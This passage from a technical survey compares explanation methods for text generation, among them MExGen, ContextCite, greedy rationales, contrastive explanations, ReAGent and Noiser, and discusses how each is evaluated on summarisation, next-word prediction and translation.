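This scalarizer requires the probability of any token in the vocabulary. An API that returns only the few most likely tokens isn't enough, because an altered article can make the original words very unlikely. If only text is available, the model has to summarise the altered article, and the scalarizer compares the new summary with the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested several ways to do this:

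| Scalarizer | How it compares the two summaries |
|---|---|
| embedding similarity | turns each summary into one vector and measures the angle between the vectors |
| BERTScore | matches individual tokens by the similarity of their vectors in context |
| BARTScore | gives the new summary to another model and measures how likely that model is to produce the original |
| entailment | uses an inference model to estimate whether each summary entails the other |

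They also tested *SUMM*, which they based on code in the SHAP library. It is almost the same as BARTScore, with a summarisation model as the second model.

The two approaches can disagree about the same removal. Without sentence 2, the model might write "Blaze wrecks library". Embedding similarity would probably remain high, but log probability does not involve the new wording. The original summary can also become much less likely while remaining the model's first choice, in which case the text-only scalarizers would show no change.

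Researchers can therefore use an inference model in two ways when they study summaries. It can check factual consistency by comparing a summary with the article, or it can act as a scalarizer by comparing the summaries generated before and after the removal. The second comparison measures the effect of the removal even if both summaries are wrong.

### MExGen

Monteiro Paes and colleagues built these scalarizers into MExGen, a framework for explaining generated text. MExGen first scores each sentence in the article. It then splits the highest-scoring sentences (at most three in the summarisation tests) into phrases of up to ten words, leaves the other sentences whole, and scores the text again. This gives the user phrase-level detail for the highest-scoring sentences without testing every phrase in the article.

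Exact Shapley values for 32 sentences would require about 4.3 billion altered articles, so MExGen uses three cheaper methods. The number of model runs for each grows only in proportion to the number of units:

- *Leave-one-out* removes each unit separately and records the drop in the score.
- *L-SHAP* calculates approximate Shapley values by removing a unit along with up to two others, all within two positions of it.
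- *C-LIME* fits a linear model, as LIME does, but uses only ten altered articles per unit and removes no more than three units at a time.

The researchers tested MExGen on the first 100 test articles from each of two news datasets, XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail. They used token probabilities from DistilBart, a model with 306 million parameters, and treated Flan-UL2, which has 20 billion, as a model that returns only text. They compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's default method for text, which groups tokens into clusters and scores each cluster. They allowed PartitionSHAP at least as many model runs as C-LIME and L-SHAP.

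Each explanation was scored by removing units in order of importance per token, so that long units had no automatic advantage. The score was the area under the curve of change in output against the share of tokens removed, up to 20%. As with comprehensiveness, higher is better.

| Model | Dataset | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBart | XSUM | 10.7 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
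| DistilBart | CNN/DM | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| Flan-UL2 | XSUM | 20.0 | 18.4 | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| Flan-UL2 | CNN/DM | 30.7 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 |

Scores for the two models are not comparable, because the DistilBart rows use log probability and the Flan-UL2 rows use SUMM. A MExGen method scores best in every row, but the lead over PartitionSHAP is large only for DistilBart. Even leave-one-out beats PartitionSHAP there, so most of the advantage probably comes from using sentences and phrases as units rather than from the attribution method. For Flan-UL2, leave-one-out is the worst of the four methods. The paper describes C-LIME as consistently the best, but L-SHAP beats it for DistilBart on CNN/DM.

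The units can't fully explain C-LIME's results, however. When the researchers gave the same sentences and phrases to the version of LIME in Captum, another explanation library, C-LIME still did better for DistilBart on XSUM. The curves measure only what happens when important text is removed, so they don't show whether the selected text alone would be enough to produce the summary.

#### Which scalarizer to use

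For DistilBart on XSUM, Monteiro Paes and colleagues made explanations with each scalarizer and evaluated them with three of the scalarizers, log probability, BERTScore and BARTScore. Under log probability and BARTScore, the best explanations were usually those made with the same scalarizer. Explanations made with log probability did well in all three evaluations, so the researchers recommend it when token probabilities are available. Among the text-only scalarizers, BERTScore came closest to log probability. Explanations made with BERTScore could even beat PartitionSHAP when evaluated with log probability.

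Some pairs of scalarizers are too similar to serve as independent checks. BARTScore and SUMM ranked the units in much the same order, as did BERTScore and embedding similarity. Log probability clearly differed from all the others.

The researchers also asked 88 machine-learning practitioners at a technology company which explanations better showed how DistilBart had produced its summaries of XSUM articles. With C-LIME, 54.5% chose the explanations that used BERTScore and 35.2% chose those that used log probability. With L-SHAP, the figures were 60.2% and 34.1%. The rest saw no difference. Participants also rated C-LIME above L-SHAP, although the two had nearly equal areas on XSUM. They did not significantly prefer C-LIME to PartitionSHAP, although PartitionSHAP had done much worse in the test on this model.

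These answers are evidence about plausibility, because the participants could see the article, the summary and the highlights, but not what DistilBart had relied on. The researchers acknowledge that the study measured perceptions. BERTScore may produce highlights that look more closely related to the summary's meaning, which is a good reason to use it when showing explanations to people, but this doesn't mean that it describes the model better.

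### One statement at a time

An explanation of a whole summary mixes the sources of all its claims. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead explain one statement, such as a sentence, by measuring its probability given the article and the preceding part of the summary. They asked Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini to summarise CNN/DM articles in up to three sentences. The articles averaged 32 sentences, with a maximum of 172, but few of these sentences were relevant to any given statement. A sentence counted as relevant if removing it changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two.

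ContextCite scores how much each source sentence contributes to a statement in the summary. Each trial removes a random subset of the source sentences, half of them on average, and records the probability of the statement. After 32 trials, ContextCite fits a linear model that gives most sentences a weight of zero, and the remaining weights are the attribution scores. The same 32 trials can be used to explain every statement in the summary, so additional statements need very little extra computation.

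Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two tests. The *top-k log-probability drop*, a form of comprehensiveness, measures how far the statement's total log probability falls when they remove the k highest-scoring sentences. The *linear datamodeling score* tests whether an attribution predicts the effects of other removals. For each altered article, they add up the scores of the remaining sentences, then compare how these sums rank the articles with how the actual probabilities rank them.

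For instance, suppose that sentences A, B and C have scores of 3, 1 and 0. The attribution predicts that the statement will be most likely with A and B (a sum of 4), less likely with only A (3) and least likely with B and C (1). If the actual probabilities are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.02, the predicted order is correct and the attribution's score is 1. Unlike the drop, this test also checks the scores of sentences outside the top k.

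ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradients, semantic similarity and leave-one-out on both tests, across CNN/DM and two question-answering datasets. In a later comparison, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, found a more mixed picture. These are some of their results on CNN/DM:

| Method | Llama-3-8B, top-1 drop | Llama-3-8B, prediction | Qwen3-8B, top-1 drop | Qwen3-8B, prediction |
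|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 52.8 | 0.94 | 51.9 | 0.94 |
| AttriBoT | 52.5 | 0.85 | 104.9 | 0.87 |
| TracLLM | 42.8 | 0.82 | 87.2 | 0.74 |
| TokenShapley | 6.8 | 0.26 | 13.0 | 0.31 |

AttriBoT is a fast approximation of leave-one-out, which directly measures the effect of deleting one sentence from a complete article. ContextCite learns from articles with about half their sentences missing. On Qwen3-8B, removing AttriBoT's top sentence has twice the effect of removing ContextCite's, but ContextCite is better at predicting the results of random removals. Trinh and colleagues point out that each method does well on the test that most resembles it.

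ContextCite's linear model assumes that the effects of separate sentences add up. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this assumption to fail when the evidence is redundant. They suggest checking the model's predictions on a few removals that were not used to fit it. A low score would be a reason not to trust that explanation.

Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of those that remain. In one example, "He" in "He sometimes visits San Francisco" refers to Charlie, whom the previous sentence introduces. Without that sentence, "He" appears to refer to John, who is mentioned earlier in the text. The deletion has then created false evidence, which may lead the model to produce a false claim.

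### Claims that depend on earlier claims

Explaining each statement separately can miss indirect sources. If a response says "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," the second statement follows from the first. Removing the birth date from the article may hardly change the second statement's probability, because the date is still in the response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ContextCite has this limitation.

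In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) build attribution graphs by applying an existing attribution method to every part of the output, scoring both the prompt and the earlier output. They set negative scores to zero and scale the rest to add up to 1. They then trace influence through the earlier output back to the prompt.

Suppose the second sentence of a summary gets 0.4 of its influence directly from article sentence A and 0.6 from the summary's first sentence, and the first sentence gets 0.1 from A and 0.9 from article sentence B. A's total influence on the second sentence is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46, and B's is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, though ordinary attribution would have given B none.

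Walker and Ewetz did not test summarisation. They used three datasets: Facts, where the model lists some of the claims in its prompt; Math, a set of word problems; and MorehopQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer. They removed prompt sentences in order of importance and measured how quickly the output became less likely. Across five attribution methods, the graph version scored better in all 80 comparisons reported in the main text, by an average of 16% on Math and 11% on the other two.

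The benefit for summaries is harder to predict. If the output is a single sentence, as in XSUM, the graph gives the same result as ordinary attribution. In longer summaries, one sentence can affect the next just because the model avoids repeating itself. Walker and Ewetz show such a case on Facts. The graph credits a claim the model had already listed, which they interpret as the model keeping track of what it has used. This may describe the influence correctly, but it could mislead a reader looking for the source of the new claim. It makes sense to report direct and indirect influence separately.

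### When the model can do without the article

Removing the relevant sentence from an article may have little effect on a model's summary if the model learned the same facts in training. XSUM's BBC articles date from 2010 to 2017, so a recent model's training data probably includes other reports of the same events.

Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned models on cybersecurity documents and then explained the models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Scores from the three methods that use the probability of the output shifted downwards after fine-tuning. The rankings of passages before and after fine-tuning agreed only partly, with an overlap of 0.34–0.56, where 1 means identical.

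They regard this as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer should score highly whether or not the model already knows its content. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the same behaviour merely unintuitive. This second view fits the definition of faithfulness to the model better, since a passage the model didn't need should score low. But a passage with a low score may still be relevant to the claim, so someone who wants evidence for the claim needs corroborative attribution.

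Memory also affects the scores in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026). The study tested faithfulness on WikiBio, where models write a biography from a list of facts, and plausibility on WikiBio and the question-answering dataset HC3. Neither is a summarisation dataset. Its ESCI method trains a small network to predict which prompt sentences influenced an output sentence. After 20,000 training queries to the large model, ESCI can explain new outputs without further queries.

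In this study, comprehensiveness is how much of the original sentence's content survives the removal, so lower is better. With entailment as the scalarizer and Llama-3.1-8B as the model, it stayed between 0.42 and 0.54 for every method that needed only text, except random selection (0.65). The paper attributes this to the models' memory, even though they were prompted to use only the listed facts.

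The scoring rule may also contribute. The entailment score compares only entailment with contradiction and ignores "neutral". If the new biography leaves out a claim, neither option fits, and the score need not be close to zero. With log probability, comprehensiveness fell as low as 0.20 for one method, so memory does not limit every scalarizer equally.

The choice of scalarizer also changed which method looked best. The table shows sufficiency minus comprehensiveness for Llama-3.1-8B, where higher is better:

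| Method | Entailment | Embedding similarity | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, using only text | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to score the sentences | 0.120 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Llama, asked to explain its own output | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| string matching | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| random | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

String matching, which selects facts that share words with the output sentence, is by far the best method under log probability but second to last under entailment. Keeping a fact with the same wording makes the exact words of the output likely, while a paraphrase can also score well under entailment. Llama's own explanations beat random selection on all three scores, but their result is positive only under entailment. A paper that used only one of these scores could reach a very different conclusion depending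 on which one it used.

### Aligning summaries with their sources

To measure plausibility, researchers need to know which parts of the article people would connect to each claim in the summary. Datasets of highlighted explanations rarely cover summarisation, but annotators can align a summary with its source. For *Controlled Text Reduction*, Slobodkin, Roit and colleagues (2022) showed trained crowdworkers a news article and a summary side by side. The workers highlighted each fact in the summary in turn and marked the smallest set of phrases in the article that fully covered it. Each pair took about 10 minutes and cost $2.

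Agreement was high, with an average IOU of 0.82 between the content words that two workers marked for the same summary sentence, although this figure comes from only three article–summary pairs. Most disagreements arose because the article stated a fact twice and the workers marked different copies, or one of them marked both. *The Power of Summary-Source Alignments* (Ernst, Shapira and colleagues, 2024) reports an IOU of 0.72 when workers aligned summaries with several news articles about the same topic, where repetition is even more likely.

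These alignments cover summaries written by people. A model's summary may include other facts, so annotators have to align it separately. If the article doesn't support a claim, the annotators will find nothing to mark. Overlap scores for the misreported profits would then be undefined or zero, even if the explanation correctly points to the sentence that the model misread.

#### Merged facts and new wording

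A summary sentence often combines several facts. In Ernst and colleagues' hand-annotated data, summary sentences averaged 1.6 aligned facts each, and each fact appeared in an average of 1.7 places in the articles. More than half of the facts appeared in at least two places.

Suppose a summary sentence combines a fact from article sentence 3 and a fact from sentence 14, and sentence 20 repeats the second fact. If an annotator marks sentences 3 and 14 and an explanation selects 3 and 20, precision and recall are both 1/2, so F1 is 0.50, even though the explanation includes a valid source for each fact. Scoring the two facts separately and accepting either sentence as the source of the second would give the explanation a perfect score. This extends the approach Glockner and colleagues used for alternative rationales in fact-checking.

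A summary sentence may align with several article sentences because it combines their facts or because the article repeats a single fact. Counts of merged sentences can confuse the two. Slobodkin and colleagues report that about 41% of summary sentences in their hand-annotated data align with more than one article sentence. For CNN/DM, an automatic alignment model gives 71%, but its alignments are rough, with a token F1 of 0.65 against the human ones.

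*Abstraction*, the use of wording that doesn't appear in the article, makes sources harder to identify. In one example from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, the article names the M54 and the summary refers to a motorway. Word matching would miss this connection. Inference models have trouble too, and *Where did you get that?* reports that they give low entailment probabilities to abstractive summary sentences. A sentence that draws a general conclusion from a whole article may have no short source.

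XSUM is difficult for overlap scores because each summary is a single, highly abstractive sentence. *Scoring Sentence Singletons and Pairs for Abstractive Summarization* (2019) finds that these summaries merge source sentences more often than CNN/DM summaries do. It also finds that the first sentence of a summary is the most likely to merge source sentences, possibly because it has to give an overview. Averaging an overlap score over a whole summary can hide this difference, so researchers should report scores for first sentences separately.

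### A recommended setting for summarisation

1. **Explain one claim at a time.** Split the summary into claims and keep the preceding part of the summary fixed when measuring each claim's probability. If a claim follows from an earlier one, report the earlier claim's sources as indirect sources.
2. **Remove sentences first.** Then divide the two or three most important sentences into phrases. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that their linear model predicted removals less well for single words than for sentences, possibly because words depend on each other more. Remove all the sentences that state the same fact together, and replace pronouns with names before testing.
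3. **Report two scalarizers.** Use the mean log probability of the claim, and have an inference model check whether newly written summaries still entail it. Write several summaries for each altered article, because the wording varies by chance, and count a neutral result as a lost claim. If token probabilities are not available, BERTScore can replace the first measure.
4. **Measure what the model can do without the article.** Keep the instruction, remove the whole article and compute both scores again. In the library example, if the mean log probability were −2.51 without any article, removing the first sentence would account for 1.10 of a possible 2.20, or half of the article's contribution.
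5. **Compare with random sentences of the same total length.** Average several draws for each claim.

If the two scalarizers favour different explanation methods, the researcher should report both rankings instead of averaging them. Log probability measures support for the exact words of a claim, while entailment measures whether its meaning is preserved, and a method can be good at finding one kind of support but not the other.

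## Language modelling

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. It writes a summary or a reply by repeating this step, adding one token each time. Each prediction can have its own rationale, so a text of 500 tokens needs up to 500 explanations, while classifying a film review needs only one.

*Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa et al., 2021) gives the example of a news sentence in which the Supreme Court, on a Tuesday, rejects "a challenge to the constitutionality of the death penalty". To predict "constitutionality", GPT-2 needs only "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the", not the day of the week. Predicting the next word, "of", probably requires little more than the word before it.

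A language model also predicts one of tens of thousands of tokens, while a sentiment model predicts one of two or three labels. Grammar, topic and style affect each token's probability, and removing part of the input can shift probability from "large" to "big" without changing the meaning of the prediction.

### Choosing which tokens to test

Many tokens can be predicted from the last few words, so removing earlier text hardly affects the prediction. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how common this is, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and texts that included news articles, government reports and book chapters. For tokens that a model predicted correctly and with a clear lead over the runner-up, they showed the model only the last 32 tokens of context, then lengthened this window until it made the same confident prediction. In long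 documents, with contexts of up to 7,000 tokens, the last 96 tokens were enough in 75–80% of cases.

The share may be lower across all tokens, since this sample leaves out tokens the models got wrong or were unsure about. A sufficient window means that removing the earlier text would change little, but it doesn't prove that the model ignored that text, which may contain redundant evidence.

Suppose a fifth of the tokens in a document depend on the wider context. On these tokens, a good explanation has a comprehensiveness of 0.50 and a random one 0.10, while both score zero on the rest. Averaged over all tokens, the scores are 0.10 and 0.02, so the difference shrinks from 0.40 to 0.08.

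Researchers can avoid this by selecting tokens first. Vakilian and colleagues compare the model's next-token probabilities given the full context, P, with those given only the last 32 tokens, Q. They use the Jensen–Shannon distance:

JSD(P, Q) = √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)), where M = (P + Q) / 2

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio between two sets of probabilities. Before P and Q are compared, each is reduced to the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. A distance above 0.6 identified 80–90% of the tokens that needed long context and wrongly included fewer than 10% of the others. The check takes one extra run on a short input and doesn't require knowing the correct next token.

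In an invented example, a novel continues "She handed the letter to", and only three next tokens are possible:

| Context | "Edith" | "him" | "her" |
|---|---|---|---|
| full text | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| last 32 tokens | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The distance is 0.78 with base-2 logarithms and 0.65 with natural logarithms, so this token passes the test either way. In closer cases the choice of base can change the result, because the maximum distance is 1 in base 2 but 0.83 with natural logarithms. If the model splits a longer name into two tokens, the second will usually fail the test, because the first already makes the second nearly certain.

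A large distance doesn't guarantee that the predicted token depends on the earlier text, since most of the change may be in the probabilities of other tokens. A second condition addresses this. In a test on questions about stories, Vakilian and colleagues looked for tokens whose probability was at least 0.05–0.07 higher with the full context. This selected more than half of the answer tokens and fewer than 5% of the other tokens in the vocabulary.

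Together, these results suggest testing a token in a long text only if the distance is above 0.6 and the token's probability is at least 0.05 higher with the full context. In effect, this rule sets a minimum null difference, using the last 32 tokens instead of an empty input. The resulting scores apply only to tokens that depend on the wider context, so researchers should report what share of tokens met both conditions.

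The rule doesn't suit prompts of 30 or 40 tokens, because the window would cover nearly all of the text. Shorter windows of 8 or 16 tokens distinguished the two kinds of token less well. For short prompts, it is better to write examples in which the decisive word is known in advance.

### The smallest context that gives the same word

Vafa and colleagues define the best rationale for a predicted token as the smallest part of the context from which the model would still predict that token:

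minimise |S|, subject to: the most likely token given S is y<sub>t</sub>

Here S is a subset of the earlier tokens, |S| is its size and y<sub>t</sub> is the token to explain. Their condition is a yes-or-no version of sufficiency. The probability of y<sub>t</sub> may fall as long as y<sub>t</sub> remains the model's most probable token.

Checking every subset is impossible for all but the shortest rationales, so they use a *greedy* search. It adds one token at a time, always choosing the one that most increases the probability of y<sub>t</sub>, and stops when y<sub>t</sub> becomes the most likely next token. In their example, the model has to predict "bark" and the rationale already contains "dogs":

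| Rationale | Probability of "bark" |
|---|---|
| "dogs" and "loud" | 0.41 |
| "dogs" and "hungry" | 0.13 |
| "dogs" and "The" | 0.04 |
| "dogs" and "and" | 0.03 |

The search adds "loud". If "bark" is now the most likely next word, the search stops. Otherwise, it tries each of the remaining words together with "loud" and "dogs". On short prompts, this method averaged 0.3 seconds per rationale, while an exhaustive search took more than a minute.

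#### Training on partial contexts

Greedy search runs the model on texts with most of the words missing, and an ordinary language model is never trained on such texts. When GPT-2's input was only the word "the", placed anywhere but at the start of the text, its top prediction for the next word was "the" again.

With a word missing, the model should ideally average over everything that word could have been. For a three-word text without its second word, this means:

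p(y<sub>3</sub> | y<sub>1</sub>) = Σ<sub>k</sub> p(y<sub>3</sub> | y<sub>1</sub>, k) × p(k | y<sub>1</sub>)

The sum covers every word k in the vocabulary, so it quickly becomes too large to compute as more words go missing. Vafa and colleagues instead train the model to approximate it. They continue training GPT-2, giving it the complete context half of the time and a random subset the other half. They choose the subset's size first, because subsets of a 1,024-token text picked completely at random would almost always contain about half of the tokens, and rationales are much smaller. The extra training took 15 hours on one graphics processor and did not worsen predictions from complete contexts.

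The idea was tested on an artificial language in which each text has 17 random binary digits, followed by whichever digit is more common. A model that has seen only three digits, all of them 1, should give a probability of about 0.79 that the final digit is 1. With ordinary training, the model's predictions did not reflect this uncertainty. Training on partial contexts corrected this.

As with other forms of retraining, the rationale then describes the fine-tuned model and not the original.

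### Planted distractors

Vafa and colleagues wrote prompts in which one earlier word determines the answer and one whole sentence is an irrelevant distractor. In one prompt, a traveller lands in Japan, mentions a dream about a grandmother, and then says "I was staying in the capital,". GPT-2 should continue with "Tokyo", and the rationale should include "Japan" and nothing from the sentence about the dream. They kept only the 175 prompts that GPT-2 completed correctly both with and without the distractor.

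For the comparison, they ranked tokens with six gradient and attention methods and added them in order until the model predicted the same word. Every rationale is therefore sufficient by construction, so the methods have to be compared on the distractor and the rationale length instead of on sufficiency.

| Method | Mean length in tokens | Length relative to the shortest possible | Avoids the distractor | Avoids it without fine-tuning |
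|---|---|---|---|---|
| greedy search | 7.1 | 1.2 times | 43% | 30% |
| attention, all layers | 14.5 | 2.6 times | 2% | 2% |
| attention, last layer | 16.7 | 2.9 times | 13% | 3% |
| gradient size | 22.5 | 4.1 times | 6% | 8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 28.1 | 5.2 times | 0% | 0% |
| attention rollout | 36.9 | 7.1 times | 12% | 5% |
| gradient × input | 38.0 | 7.4 times | 1% | 0% |

*Attention rollout combines the attention weights of successive layers.*

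For every method, at least 99% of the rationales contained the decisive word. This is a weak test for the longer rationales, which contain much of the prompt. Length also affects the distractor test. In a 48-token prompt with a 20-token distractor, 7 tokens chosen at random would avoid the distractor 1.6% of the time, while 38 tokens would always include some of it. Greedy search avoids the distractor far more often than a random choice of the same length would, but it outperforms the other methods partly because it stops sooner and so produces shorter rationales.

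Zhao and Shan repeated the test on a smaller version of GPT-2 and cut every method's rationale to the length that greedy search had chosen. They also included their own method, ReAGent. The last column below, calculated from the other two, gives the possible range for rationales that pass both tests.

| Method | Contains the decisive word | Avoids the distractor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| greedy search | 100% | 67% | 67% |
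| attention, last layer | 90% | 75% | 64–75% |
| attention, all layers | 94% | 71% | 64–71% |
| ReAGent | 93% | 71% | 64–71% |
| Gradient SHAP | 100% | 59% | 59% |
| attention rollout | 36% | 93% | 29–36% |

When rationales are the same length, greedy search no longer has a clear lead, and when attention rollout avoids the distractor, it usually misses the decisive word too. A distractor test should therefore compare rationales of the same length and count one as correct only if it includes the decisive word and excludes the distractor.

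The test also assumes that the model doesn't use the distractor sentence. A model that gives the same answer without the sentence doesn't need it, but the sentence may still affect the model's probabilities when it is present.

### Collecting highlights for the next word

People can't easily highlight the reasons a story ends with a word such as "refuse", because many earlier words make it a little more likely. Vafa and colleagues therefore turned the task into a guessing game. They used Lambada, a collection of passages whose final word people can predict only from the wider context, and excluded passages where the final word had already appeared.

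One person, the selector, reads the whole passage and ranks the 15 words that would most help someone guess its last word. The word just before the last word must be ranked first. A second person, the predictor, sees the ranked words one at a time in that order, with spaces showing how far apart they are, and guesses after each one without being told whether the guess is right. The human rationale is all the words revealed up to the first guess that matches the answer or is a synonym of it.

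This procedure resembles the one for the model, since both search for a small set of words that is enough to produce the answer. The 107 human rationales average 6 words. A second pair of people repeated the task for 15% of the passages (only about 16), and agreement was fairly good (κ = 0.63). A poor ranking makes a rationale longer than necessary, and the predictor's knowledge and luck also affect where it ends.

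| Method | Mean length in tokens | IOU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| greedy search | 17.9 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| attention, all layers | 48.7 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| attention, last layer | 54.6 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| gradient size | 60.2 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

Greedy search agrees best with people, but again its rationales are much shorter. An explanation that includes all ten tokens of a human rationale has an F1 of 0.71 if it is 18 tokens long, but only 0.34 if it is 49 tokens long. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the first five tokens from each method, attention averaged over all layers did better than greedy search.

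Every rationale contains the token just before the answer, because the model needs it to make any prediction. The human rationales contain the same token by rule, so some overlap is guaranteed. Researchers should leave this token out of the overlap score and compare methods at several fixed lengths, with random words as a baseline.

### Word alignments in translation

A translation model predicts each word from the source sentence and the part of the translation it has already generated. Greedy search can add tokens from either. Vafa and colleagues tested this search on German–English translation, where people have marked which source words correspond to which translated words. These *word alignments* can serve as highlights.

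On 500 sentence pairs, greedy rationales had a token F1 of 0.24 against the alignments, compared with at most 0.16 for the other methods. They also contained 4.9 tokens on average, while the others had more than 10. The methods were much closer on their first choice of source token, which was correct 66% of the time for attention over all layers, 64% for greedy search and 63% for gradient size. (The study's IOU figures are higher than its F1 figures, which is impossible for any single pair of sets, so the two columns probably use different kinds of average.)

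Alignments show which words correspond, but the model may need other words to translate correctly. German "sie" can mean "she", "it" or "they", and the right translation may depend on a noun in an earlier sentence. An explanation that correctly points to that noun would lose precision, because the alignment links only "sie" and its translation.

To test faithfulness, Vafa and colleagues joined two unrelated sentence pairs into one example, so that each pair served as a distractor for the other. Greedy rationales averaged 0.12 source tokens from the wrong sentence, compared with 0.40 for gradient size, the next best method. However, 9% of greedy rationales contained at least one such token, compared with 6% for gradient size. This test requires no human highlights and would work for any task where two inputs can be joined without affecting each other.

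### Why one word and not another

When a language model predicts a word, it settles several things at once, such as the word's grammatical form and its meaning, and an ordinary explanation of the prediction mixes these together. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary attribution methods often give the highest score to "from". That is correct in a sense, since "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model predicted "barking" rather than "walking".

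A *contrastive explanation* asks why the model predicted one word, the target, instead of another, the *foil*. To compute it by erasure, researchers remove a word and subtract the effect on the foil from the effect on the target:

score(i) = [q(target | x) − q(target | x without i)] − [q(foil | x) − q(foil | x without i)]

Here q is the model's raw score for a word before it is converted into a probability. For gradient methods, researchers take the gradient of the difference between the two raw scores. The numbers below are invented, but they follow the pattern in the example:

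| Word removed | "barking" | "crying" | "walking" | Ordinary score | Instead of "crying" | Instead of "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | | | |
| "from" | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "dog" | 5.5 | 6.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| "stop" | 7.0 | 5.2 | 7.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.5 |

Removing "from" makes all three verbs less likely by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. "Dog" makes barking more likely than crying, and "stop" makes barking more likely than walking, since people more often want to stop a dog from barking.

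#### Effects on the two kinds of score

For removal tests, a foil reduces the vocabulary to two labels, so researchers can use the target's share of the two labels' combined probability as m(x) in the usual formulas. In the example, the share of "barking" against "crying" is 0.88. Removing "dog" lowers it to 0.27, which gives a comprehensiveness of 0.61, while removing "from" leaves it unchanged. Without the foil, "from" would look more important than "dog".

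The correct highlights for computing overlap scores depend on the foil. People asked "Why barking?" might mark any of the three words, while "Why barking instead of crying?" should lead them to mark "dog". Annotators therefore need to see the same foil that the attribution method uses. The Lambada highlights were collected without a foil, so they suit ordinary explanations better than contrastive ones.

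Yin and Neubig used grammatical rules instead of annotators to mark the evidence for a prediction. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "herself" would be wrong because "teenagers" is plural, so their rule marks "teenagers". Across 12 such patterns and two models, contrastive explanations generally ranked the marked word higher than ordinary explanations did, and the ordinary ones did not always beat random scores. For most attribution methods, the advantage of contrastive explanations grew with the distance between the evidence and the predicted word.

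A grammatical rule identifies the words a model should use, which may differ from the words it does use. In the teenagers sentence, "Many" and "were" also indicate a plural, so an explanation that highlights either word could be faithful and still count as wrong.

Ten graduate students also tried to guess which of two words GPT-2 had rated more likely. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 63–64% with an ordinary one and 65–66% with a contrastive one. The improvement from contrast was statistically significant but small.

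Yin and Neubig grouped foils by the evidence that separated them from the target. Female pronouns formed a group when the target was "he", and plural nouns formed one when the target was a singular noun. A researcher can therefore often use one foil for each distinction of interest, such as gender, number or topic, instead of testing the whole vocabulary.

### ReAGent and Noiser

Zhao and Shan designed ReAGent for models that give access to their output probabilities but not their internals. It replaces a random 30% of the context with words predicted by RoBERTa and measures how far the target's probability falls. It then raises the scores of the replaced tokens in line with the drop, lowers the others, and repeats with a new random selection. It stops once replacing the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores leaves the target among the model's top three predictions.

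They used the soft scores to test it on six GPT and OPT models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. The tasks were the distractor prompts, biographies (WikiBio) and questions about short stories (TellMeWhy). The table gives soft comprehensiveness, averaged over the models, as the logarithm of its ratio to the score of a random attribution.

| Task | ReAGent | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| distractor prompts | 5.40 | 1.87 (Integrated Gradients) |
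| TellMeWhy | 4.50 | 2.16 (attention) |
| WikiBio | 1.98 | 1.91 (LIME) |

The large lead on the distractor prompts almost disappears on WikiBio, where the continuation is much more open-ended. The inputs for the three tasks average only 35 to 50 tokens, so the results provide little evidence about wider context. On the two longer-output tasks, the scores also cover every fifth generated token, including tokens that depend only on the last few words.

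ReAGent's lead has not held up well on newer models. Huang and Chan tested it on instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, equalising the expected amount of retained text. On TellMeWhy and WikiBio, it beat random scores on sufficiency for both models but did worse than random on comprehensiveness. They limited ReAGent to 32 steps to save computation, but Zhao and Shan found it needed about 100 to 360 on average, so this may not be a fair test of the full method.

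Noiser, from Ghasemi Madani and colleagues, changes the context less. For each token, it finds the largest amount of random noise that can be added to the token's embedding without changing the model's prediction. It then adds the smallest of these amounts to each token separately and uses the drop in the target's probability as the token's score. No prediction changes at this noise level, which should keep the inputs closer to what the model can handle.

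The tests covered six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Scores combine soft sufficiency and soft comprehensiveness, measured relative to random attributions on a logarithmic scale.

| Task | Noiser | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Known: complete a factual sentence | 1.81 | 0.59 (gradient × input) |
| distractor prompts | 5.07 | 3.01 (occlusion) |
| WikiBio: continue a biography | 5.58 | 3.67 (occlusion) |

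Noiser has the best score for every model on all three tasks, although the soft scores may favour it. The figures for the distractor prompts also need checking, because the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma models have identical scores to four decimal places for eight of the nine competing methods. This is probably a copying error.

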